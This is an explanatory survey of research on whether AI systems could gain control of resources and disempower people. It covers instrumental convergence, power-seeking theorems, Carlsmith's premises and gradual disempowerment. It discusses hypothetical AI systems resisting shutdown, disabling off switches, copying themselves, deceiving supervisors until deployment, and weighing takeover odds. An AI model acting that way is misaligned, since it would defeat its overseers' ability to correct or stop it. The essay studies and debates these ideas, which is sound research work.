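# Whether AI Systems Could Come to Control Information and Resources, and the Dispute over Framing the Question in Human Terms

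## What it means for an AI system to control information and resources

Researchers in AI safety, technology governance and philosophy study whether AI systems could come to decide how a society uses its data, money and machinery, and whether people could then reverse this. They disagree about how likely such control is and about whether the question is a good one. Some think it attributes human ambitions to machines, and others think it treats human control as the only standard worth having.

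Most of the dispute is about AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task someone has given them, over many steps. A chatbot can draft a letter for a person to send, while an agent can also look up the address, send the letter, read the reply and pay the invoice that comes with it.

To do such work, an agent needs some of the things organisations run on. It needs data, such as customer records and stock levels, and login credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give one computer system access to another. Depending on the job, it may also need money, computing power, or a connection to infrastructure such as warehouses and power grids. Some jobs also require the authority to decide which supplier gets a contract or which patient comes first. An agent can fairly easily use one of these things to get another. It can use a credential to open an account,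 spend the money in the account on renting computing power, and use that computing power to run more copies of itself.

### Four degrees of control

Imagine a manufacturer that installs an AI agent in its purchasing department. At first the agent reads the stock list, the catalogues and last year's invoices and recommends orders, but a human buyer places them. The agent already has access, which is the technical ability to read data or use a resource, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a hurried IT department may issue a login that opens the whole finance system when the job requires only the stock list. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could bring about a catastrophe, therefore asks assessors to look at what a system can actually cause as well as what its owners permit.

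After six months of good recommendations, the company lets the agent place orders itself up to $10,000 a week. This is delegated authority, meaning permission to decide or spend that a person has given and can withdraw, in this case with one email from the finance director. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, distinguishes this authority from autonomy, which is how independently the system carries out its decisions in practice. A manager might check every order from an agent with a high spending limit and none from an agent with a low one.

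Some years on, the human buyers have left. The suppliers' own software negotiates with the agent directly, and nobody at the firm remembers why it pays one steel mill more than another. The finance director may still switch the agent off, and every contract confirms this, but production would stop for two months and the firm might not survive. So the agent's choices stand. It has effective control: its choices settle the outcome, whatever the formal rules say. (Whether these are really the agent's choices, or those of the vendor that configured it, is a further question.)

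Finally, suppose the agent keeps some of the firm's working capital in a digital account, and only the agent's software holds the key. No employee can open the account and no bank can freeze it. The agent would then have irrevocable control, meaning control that no person or institution can take back in practice. People disagree about whether an AI system could hold resources this way for long.

Official definitions tend to combine the last two degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition but bases its whole classification on the difference between the two. This seems right, because a cost can fall, or an owner can decide to pay it. The manufacturer could hire new buyers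 and have them work alongside the agent for a year before switching it off, but no amount of time or money would recover a key that nobody has.

The four degrees need not occur in order. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers still formally approve the decisions. If the human buyer approves all 300 of the agent's recommendations in a morning, the agent may effectively control purchasing before anyone has delegated anything to it. This is more likely when the system is competent, because, as *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out, people defer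 to a system they believe is better than they are, which creates an informal hierarchy.

The degree of control an AI system has also doesn't indicate how much it controls. Authority over a national power grid is a serious matter even if a minister could revoke it tomorrow, while control of an account holding forty dollars matters little even if no one can recover the money.

### When AI gains power and when people lose it

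Even if an AI system acquires a great deal of information and resources, people haven't necessarily lost anything. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) examined the step from AI systems' gains to people's losses, which he thought other writers had neglected. He focused on takeover, in which AI systems gain effective control by their own actions and against human wishes.

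Bales first distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get someone else to do what they would not otherwise have done. People who worry that AI systems will seek power mostly have in mind money, technology and other things that help with many different goals, all of which are forms of power-to.

Human disempowerment comes in three forms. Domination is illegitimate power over people. A good basketball coach has power over the team, but this isn't domination because the players consent and benefit. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build decent lives for themselves, with food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. One form can occur without another. Bales imagines humans who keep most of the Earth and flourish there while AI systems settle the rest of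 the galaxy. Nobody in this scenario is incapacitated, but humanity is disenfranchised because it has no say in most of what happens.

Bales shows that people would not necessarily lose power if AI systems gained it. The argument that they would assumes that whenever one party gains power, another loses it, which confuses two meanings of the word. Domination requires a victim, but a party can gain power-to, the ability to do things, without taking it from anyone. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and leaves millions of patients with more power to live as they like. AI systems are supposed to gain power-to, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

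He then finds two arguments that would work. AI systems might seek power over people as a means of using their labour or of stopping them from interfering. This requires the systems to be in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to need their labour or be threatened by their resistance. The argument is also stronger if the systems would gain more by force than by trade. Often they wouldn't, because people retaliate when attacked and would have other AI systems to help them.

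The other argument, which requires no such zone, is that some resources are scarce, and a system that takes enough of them leaves people short even if it never gives anyone an order. This argument depends almost entirely on the system having what Bales calls broadly-scoped goals, which extend over long periods and large scales. A trading system built to make as much money as possible, with no end date, might have a use for all the world's resources, while one built to advise on one stock within the next minute has little use for them.

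Bales ends with ten claims that the case for radical disempowerment relies on. Four are about goals: some AI systems will be goal-driven, some of these will have broadly scoped goals, humans will lack the control to make those goals safe, and seeking power will help the systems achieve them. Three are about the systems' position: they will be much more capable than humans at relevant tasks, they will outnumber us, and we will voluntarily give them substantial power. The last three are about the systems' environment: the Goldilocks zone exists, force works better than cooperation, and AI systems will acquire power-to in settings where this means others lose theirs. Radical disempowerment does not require all ten claims to be true, and would not be certain even if they were.

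The easiest of these claims to accept is that people will hand over power voluntarily, since a company could do so just by buying AI systems after six months of good results. It is much harder to establish in advance that some systems will have goals without limit, or that force will work better than trade. Bales himself calls the existing arguments speculative and the matter unsettled. He also does not assume that every loss of human power would be bad, and gives the example of a cruel dictator who loses control of a country.

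People can also lose power without any AI system gaining it. Bales mentions two ways this could happen, but sets them aside as outside his topic. A small group might use AI to subdue everyone else, or the spread of AI might make the world too complex for people to understand and steer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) goes further, defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, commanding the machines matters only indirectly, and disruption alone can cause a loss of control. If the purchasing agent's forecasts go badly wrong after the experienced buyers have retired, the manufacturer can no longer keep its production lines supplied. The firm has lost control of its purchasing, although the agent has not gained it.

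Some definitions of loss of control, such as the one in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), include both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. People can cede control to a system that has no ambitions, but a system that undermines control does seem to need something like a goal.

### Agency without an inner life

The agency needed for control can be quite modest. Thin agency means choosing actions because they lead to an outcome, with no claim about feelings, consciousness or desire. Suppose a spreadsheet rule orders paper whenever stock falls below 200 boxes. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the rule keeps sending it orders. An AI purchasing agent that detects the missing deliveries and switches to another supplier is choosing its actions by their results. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a similar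 definition from earlier work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues: an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if it detected that its decisions affected the world differently.

The philosopher Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). None of them requires consciousness by definition. In the minimal sense, a system is goal-directed if describing it as having a goal helps predict what it will do. A chess program is goal-directed in this sense, unlike a pocket calculator. In a more demanding sense, a goal-directed system represents how valuable different outcomes are, works out which actions lead to them, and chooses accordingly. Thin agency is closer to this demanding form, but it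 still doesn't require a machine to feel anything.

On Dung's dimensions, a system's agency can also change while the underlying model stays the same. While the purchasing agent only recommends, it has very little efficacy, because a person must act on its output. Giving it a payment tool sharply increases its efficacy. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) list similar marks of growing agency and one that Dung's list lacks, the ability to reach a goal without instructions on how to do so. They insist that none of this moves responsibility from people to machines.

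Many philosophers require more than thin agency before they call something an agent. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) follows a tradition that explains action by beliefs and desires, and concludes that AI agents appear to lack the fundamental features of genuine agency. That may well be correct, but a system can lack those features and still have thin agency. The purchasing agent, for example, may find another supplier whether or not it "really" acts.

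### Two criticisms that are easy to confuse

Anthropomorphism is attributing human motives, feelings or traits to something that is not human. If the purchasing agent buys nine months' worth of copper, the warehouse manager might call it greedy. Greed involves craving, and nothing in the warehouse is evidence of craving. The agent may simply have calculated that copper would cost more in spring. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a psychological model by Nicolas Spatola and colleagues in which attributing thought and attributing emotion are separate processes. On this model, the manager can credit the agent with some planning without attributing greed to it.

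Anthropocentrism is taking human beings as the standard of mind or agency, or taking human interests as the only ones that count. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) gives an example of the first kind. Suppose a language model has learned a general method of addition that differs from the one people use. Someone who denies that it can really add, just because its method isn't ours, mistakes the human method for addition itself. The second kind is ethical. A person who asks only whether humans stay in charge, and never how animals or (if they turn out to have interests) machines would fare, treats human interests as the only ones that count.

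The criticisms of anthropomorphism and anthropocentrism can have opposite effects on how threatening AI systems look, though people often make them together, as if both simply meant "too human". Removing anthropomorphism usually makes the systems look less threatening, because they are no longer assumed to be greedy or to lust for power. They can look more threatening without the anthropocentric standard of mind, because a system no longer needs humanlike desires to count as pursuing something. A critic who argues that machines cannot have goals because they lack human feelings avoids anthropomorphism but applies that anthropocentric standard. Millière and Rathkopf warn against this pattern in research on language models and recommend experiments instead. The ethical criticism suggests that a loss of human control might not be so bad, but this may depend on attributing interests to machines,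 which anyone wary of anthropomorphism will want to see proved.

### The five positions

There are five positions in this debate. The first, instrumental convergence, is that the same intermediate steps are useful for very different goals, so capable goal-pursuing systems would tend to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Those who warn of gradual disempowerment expect people to hand over one decision after another until they have little influence left, without any seizure of power. Sceptics reply that machines want nothing, and that people who fear their ambitions are projecting human psychology onto software. A fourth position, taken in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026), is that the power lies with the companies and authorities that build, buy and deploy these systems. Others argue that it is wrong to measure agency against human minds or to judge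 how good a future is by whether humans control it.

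## The argument that goal-pursuing systems would acquire resources

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that people could expect an advanced AI system to protect itself, keep its goals unchanged, improve itself and acquire resources, even if they knew nothing about its purpose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this argument in 2012. He called an instrumental goal, one pursued for the sake of another goal, convergent if achieving it would make a wide range of final goals more likely to succeed in a wide range of situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such goals, and his list also includes better technology.

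Suppose, for example, that the manufacturer's purchasing agent has the goal of keeping the production line supplied with steel. A bigger budget would let it buy ahead of price rises, and more computing power would improve its forecasts. Changing its goal to spending as little as possible would be bad for its current goal, because the steel might run out. The same would be true if the agent bought vaccines or paper clips.

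In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell applied the idea to off switches, pointing out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. If the robot chooses actions by whether they get the coffee fetched, disabling its off switch may count as a step towards that goal, even if the robot has no will to live. Russell's broader question is how people could permanently keep power over machines more powerful than they are.

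The argument is supposed to require only thin agency, and its defenders present it as a correction to anthropomorphism. The philosopher Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. A superintelligent system might care only about making paperclips or dancing the Macarena, so nobody should assume that it has human ambitions. Instrumental convergence then implies that it would seek resources anyway. Gallow notes that one could object at an earlier step by asking why an intelligent system needs desires at all, when most technology works without them. He sets that doubt aside to see what follows if the system does have goals.

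### Carlsmith's six premises

Seeking some resources is still a long way from disempowering humanity. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out the steps between them. By 2070, he suggested:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do.
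2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
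6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, which means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the probability that all six hold is the product of their conditional probabilities. Carlsmith's total was about 5%, which he called highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The total can be low without much doubt about any single premise, since six premises at 60% each multiply to just under 5%. For the same reason, modest changes to the probabilities of several premises can double the total.

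Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth premises. If power helps with nearly every goal, it is hard to find a useful goal that gives a system no reason to seek power. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking system with a nuclear accident. The system would work against anyone trying to correct it, whereas contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stop the cleanup.

He also considers the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species, and finds it suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. They also played no part in the evolution of humans, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI systems.

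### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Several researchers have tried to replace such comparisons with proofs. The philosopher David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) describes a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent divides its resources among separate regions of the universe. Roughly, the agent will take the resources from any region it is indifferent to if they would serve its goals better elsewhere. The model makes quite specific assumptions about how regions and resources work.

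The best-known theorem, from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), is more general. Turner, Smith and colleagues wanted to find out whether the expectation of power-seeking was just anthropomorphism, as Yann LeCun, Melanie Mitchell and others had suggested. They used Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of decision-making. The world has a finite number of states, and in each one the agent can take a finite number of actions, which lead to other states with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives each state a number for how good it is for the agent's goal. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Nothing in this model corresponds to wanting power for its own sake.

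Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability, starting there, to achieve a range of goals. In symbols:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards under a given goal. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. R(s) is the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

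Suppose an agent can end up in any of five states, where it will stay forever, and one of them is "switched off". Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so an optimal agent switches off in one case out of five and keeps running in the other four. A running agent also has more power under the definition. An agent that is already off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that is still running and can choose among the other four states has a power of 4/5, the average of the highest of four draws.

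Turner and colleagues use "most" to count the ways of shuffling rewards among states, so the theorem doesn't need random rewards. For example, any five different numbers, say 10, 7, 4, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the five states in 120 ways, and only 24 of these put the 10 on "off". They prove that if one action leaves open all the options that another does, after a relabelling of states, and more besides, then the first action tends to be optimal and to give the agent more power. The precise conditions concern which states the agent can reach by which route. It follows that agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time tend to avoid any shutdown state they can never leave. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one final screen while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes open, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's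 real scoring.

This result supports the view that the argument requires only thin agency, because the tendency comes from the layout of the environment. But the result is about keeping options open, which is much narrower than taking over. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else.

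Optimal agents do not necessarily seek power in this sense. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a small counterexample with uniformly random rewards. Going north gives the agent a power of 3/4 and going northeast gives it 2/3, but northeast has a two-thirds chance of being optimal and north only one-third. This can happen because power is an average over goals, so an action that is much better for a few goals can have a higher average than one that is slightly better for most of them.

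### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

Gallow's main criticism is that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that resources would be useful for a system to have with the claim that pursuing them would be rational. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he won't try to become one, because trying would take too much time and might well fail. Similarly, a system whose goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop new technology first, since that would delay the milk.

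To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly selected desires. If Sia faces a one-off choice between two actions, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second, whatever the actions are. So if only one of them acquires resources, someone who doesn't know Sia's desires has no reason to expect her to choose it over the other.

This is consistent with the four-in-five result because the two cases differ. In the five-state case, keeping the agent running leaves four further choices, and Gallow agrees that Sia would lean towards actions that give her more choices later. He finds two other biases, towards preserving her present desires and towards leaving less to chance. The last bias can be slight. In one example with three actions, Sia has a 38% probability of choosing the most predictable one and a 29% probability of choosing the least predictable.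 He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Improving her own mind might leave more to chance, because Sia wouldn't know what she would choose afterwards.

Gallow also lets Sia care about her actions themselves, not just their results. If her main desire is to calculate digits of π, she might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to disempower humanity, even if she could calculate faster afterwards. In the five-state case, only the end states carry rewards, so the agent has no reason to avoid any way of reaching them. A real system might have an aversion to ignoring an instruction to shut down, and that aversion could outweigh the benefits of staying on.

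Other philosophers have challenged further parts of the thesis. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes a claim Gallow accepts, that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to it, because the agent no longer has the goal when the means would be needed. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines what it means for an action to "promote" a goal and casts doubt on whether existing accounts support a dangerous form of convergence.

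How much power a system would pursue is a separate question. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says the argument for catastrophe requires that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He gives the example that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A system could likewise value power but not enough to pursue it at the expense of other things it values. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that nation-states seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give at least some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

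This gap between some power and catastrophic power is serious, because many imperfect goals wouldn't lead a system from one to the other. Thorstad gives the example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. It is misaligned, but that error gives little reason to expect it to seize power. Defenders can answer that a system could place some value on people and still accept their disempowerment if it cared much more about something else. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping" and regards it as a possibility that needs its own evidence.

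### Why counting goals predicts so little

Thorstad objects to the way the theorem uses shuffled rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If someone shuffled his values among helping, robbing, blackmailing and murdering her, most of the resulting people would be criminals, but that doesn't mean he avoided being one by luck. His values came from his upbringing and his capacity to learn, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to commit one. Carlsmith credits a similar comparison to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is a poor reason to expect a particular car not to work.

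He also shows that the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the modeller replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only does something harmless like counting sheep. Dreamland has more options than the rest of the environment, so the theorem now implies that most agents would go there. In the five-state case, replacing "off" with six sleeping states makes sleep the outcome in six draws out of ten, up from one in five.

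A defender could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then people could solve the shutdown problem by building a Dreamland. It seems better to reply that a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep in one room is much like counting them in another, and value all the rooms about equally. But that reply abandons the counting that made shutdown look unlikely. The four-in-five figure therefore applies to randomly assigned rewards and doesn't measure the chance that a real system would resist being switched off.

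Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some shuffled rewards may be more likely than others. They still worried that it might be hard to specify a goal that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Whether it is hard depends on how people train AI systems.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

Real AI systems are almost never optimal, and they don't necessarily pursue the reward their designers used in training. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) addressed the first problem by replacing optimality with retargetability, which roughly means that changing a system's goal or settings can redirect its choices from one group of outcomes to another. If one group is larger, there are more ways to direct the system towards it. Many decision procedures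 are retargetable, including some that are far from optimal.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind address the second problem with a mathematical proof, without any experiments on trained systems. They begin with the goals that fit everything an agent did in training, and there is often more than one. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" produced the same behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

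Suppose such an agent reaches a situation unlike any in training, where it can shut down or carry on. Training did not constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so shuffling those rewards yields another goal that fits the training equally well. If shutting down is best under one goal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can return to repeatedly gives a new goal. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once but the other reward many times, so under the new goal it is better to stay on. If n states allow this swap, each goal under which shutdown is best has n counterparts under which staying on is best. Avoiding shutdown is then best under at least n/(n+1) of the goals in each such set. With four such states, the share is again four-fifths.

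Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions this argument requires. During training, the agent learns a goal at random from those compatible with its training. There are finitely many states and actions, rewards are never negative, and the agent gives a lot of weight to the future. The agent also can't return from the new situation to any state it encountered in training.

The proof partly answers Thorstad's objection because it takes some account of training. But it applies the counting to situations that training didn't cover, and its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of a random choice there. If learning to obey shutdown commands in a thousand offices makes a system likely to obey one in a new office, its goals aren't random in the sense the proof requires. Thorstad expects systems trained on a broad range of material to carry over what they learn in roughly this way. He accepts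 that training can produce the wrong goal, as it did for an agent that was supposed to open chests with keys and learned to hoard the keys. He thinks such mistakes become rarer and less extreme as systems grow more capable, and notes that the known examples often involve very simple systems.

In a small test, Thorstad told GPT-4o, which he described as far from the best model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, a scenario he took from Russell. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that a language model can recognise an absurd reading of its instructions, but much weaker evidence about how an agent with real laboratories and budgets would behave, because a system can give the right answer about ethics without acting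 on it.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that training could both hide and strengthen a harmful goal. A system with a harmful long-term goal might behave well as long as it expects supervisors to penalise anything else. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, which would reinforce the goal behind it. Once the system detected that training was over, it could seek power more directly. More training might therefore not help, but this argument applies only to a system that already has such a goal and can tell training from deployment.

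### When seeking power would pay

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends instrumental convergence against Gallow and Thorstad. Using a model with fewer assumptions about goals and environments than the earlier theorems, he finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that this often predicts little. For example, an agent might have to choose between acquiring a shipping fleet and a laboratory. Each would help with goals that the other wouldn't, and there may be no answer to which gives the agent more power unless its goal is known. Tarsney thinks the prediction is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about whichever outcome it ranked highest, so almost any goal would give it a reason to want such power.

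Carlsmith's own later work comes to a related conclusion. He now divides the conditions for a rational takeover attempt into three groups. The system must be able to make and carry out plans, and must include takeover among the plans it considers. Its goals must concern outcomes in the world over a long enough period, because taking over the world is no help to a system that has to deliver coffee in five minutes and can't take over that fast. And its incentives must favour the attempt, which depends on several things:

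- how likely the attempt is to succeed
- how much better success would be, by the system's own standards, than its best peaceful alternative
- how bad failure would be
- how strongly the system objects to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing

Some made-up numbers show how these interact. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and its best peaceful alternative at 80. It has reason to try only if its chance of success is above 80%. If failure is worth −100, perhaps because people would retrain or delete the system, the threshold rises to 90%. If failure is again worth 0 but the system dislikes the necessary deception enough to subtract 30 from the value of the attempt, even certain success is worth only 70, and the system should choose the peaceful alternative.

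Carlsmith argues that the classic argument could skip most of this because it assumed that takeover would be very easy. If a system is almost certain to succeed, it hardly matters how bad failure would be, and even a slight preference for the world after takeover can be enough. He recalls an example from Bostrom in which a system whose only task is to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Restraints are also less effective when there are many easy routes to power. A system that refuses to lie might find a plan that requires no lies, or one that its internal definition of lying doesn't cover.

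Without that assumption, the details of a system's motivations matter a lot. If a system could take over only by hacking data centres and deceiving staff, a fairly crude aversion to both might be enough to stop it from trying. The same reasoning applies to lesser forms of power-seeking, such as a system interfering with its own shutdown or copying itself to another computer, though these may be easier to get away with. Carlsmith thinks the incentives of such weaker systems matter partly because they could help people make later, stronger systems safe. He is more hopeful about preventing any single system from becoming able to take over alone than about preventing several systems with different goals from becoming able to do so together.

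## The argument that people would hand over control step by step

People could also lose control to AI systems that never try to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that incremental progress in AI could permanently end human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden jump in ability or coordinated bid for power. Companies, governments and individuals would each hand work and decisions to AI systems because the systems were cheaper, faster or more pleasant to deal with, and nobody would have to decide that humanity as a whole should have less power.

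Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. They think it matters more that institutions can't run without people. Even a factory owner who doesn't care about the staff has to pay them enough to turn up, and even a government that doesn't care about its citizens needs them to pay taxes, work in its offices and serve in its army. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. If AI systems could do the work instead, strikes would lose their force and the factory owner would have less reason to pay anyone.

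Governments have seized property, revoked rights and organised genocide. But because even the worst of them needed people, those people had some influence, and a state that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. The worry is that AI would remove this limit on how badly governments can treat people.

### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. People mostly earn money by working, and businesses have a reason to provide what they want to spend it on. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people the more complicated ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually do the more complicated tasks too, leaving workers with nothing to move on to. In one simplified model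 they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so the early years might look reassuring.

Several incentives favour using AI over people. A company can copy a purchasing agent for the price of the computing power, while a human buyer takes years to train. Employing a person also means paying payroll taxes and following minimum wage and safety rules, which have few equivalents for AI. And if students expect agents to do the buying, fewer of them will train as buyers. The company then finds it harder to hire one and relies more on the agent.

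The result might be relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. It might instead be absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they have needed people to carry them. A custom can harm the people who follow it, but one that ruins them tends to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and respond to most cultural material, harmful ideas could spread without this limit.

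Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies now show similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. This is decent evidence that a pattern can pass from one model to another through public text. But people found Sydney entertaining and posted the conversations themselves, so the pattern still depended on humans to spread it.

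The state depends on people who can refuse its orders. Police officers may decline to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours, and a government that mistreats its soldiers risks a coup. Automated police and weapons would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance could let the state stop a protest before it began. If AI systems also draft and interpret laws, citizens may need another AI system to find out what the law requires.

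Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these three parts of society can be harmful as well as protective. If companies stop needing workers, for example, voters can demand that the state tax the companies and pay everyone an income. But companies can also influence the state and the public, as the tobacco industry did for decades by using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing staff has a motive to lobby for looser rules, which let it replace more staff and spend more on lobbying. People who are fond of their AI companions may also see less reason to object.

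Having the state pay everyone's income can also make citizens more vulnerable. They are better off than they would be with no income, but they lose their economic leverage over the state. The state gains leverage over them, since their welfare depends on the government staying responsive.

### A state that stops living on wages

Some invented figures show how a government's incentives could change. Suppose a country raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion from taxes on wages and $20 billion from companies. A schooling programme that raises wages by 5% brings in an extra $4 billion a year, so even a finance minister who doesn't care about children has a reason to fund it. A general strike that stops all work for a month costs the treasury about $6.7 billion in wage taxes.

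Twenty years later, the constitution hasn't changed and every citizen can still vote. The country still raises $100 billion, but $90 billion comes from companies that run AI systems and only $10 billion from wages. The same schooling programme now brings in $0.5 billion, and the same strike costs about $0.8 billion.

The government couldn't avoid this by raising taxes on wages. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, give a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise from labour as a share of GDP:

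(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to capital, and ε reflects how much the amount of taxable work responds to taxation. If ε is 1 and workers receive 60% of income, the maximum is 37.5% of GDP. If their share falls to 10%, the maximum is about 9%.

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the units of text that AI companies bill for. The tax could restore government revenue, but that revenue would still come from AI instead of citizens' work. They would charge only final consumers, which might preserve a little of citizens' leverage, since the state would then have some interest in people having money to spend.

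Both papers compare such a country to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. According to Kulveit and colleagues, citizens who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. Irwin and colleagues claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend much of their oil money on public jobs, healthcare and schooling for citizens. These two countries suggest that a state can look after people whose work it doesn't need while giving them little say, which is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment.

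Neither paper tests the comparison with oil states against data, and it could either overstate or understate the risk that citizens lose power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so a country's existing institutions may matter more than where its money comes from. But even the richest oil monarchy needs people to staff its police, army and ministries, and a state with capable enough AI might not. Multinational technology companies can also shift their profits to countries with lower taxes, whereas oil fields can't move. A government that depended on AI profits might therefore have to please the companies that earned them, and the power citizens lost would then pass to a small group of people.

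### How far the argument avoids anthropomorphism

None of this requires an AI system to want power. The manufacturer wants cheaper steel, the purchasing agent finds it, and the human buyers leave. Kulveit and colleagues say the process requires no scheming by AI systems, or even any agentic action. Each system could do exactly what its owner asked, so they think it isn't enough to make individual systems follow their designers' intentions. Gallow's and Thorstad's objections to instrumental convergence don't apply to this argument, because it doesn't depend on what goals AI systems would have.

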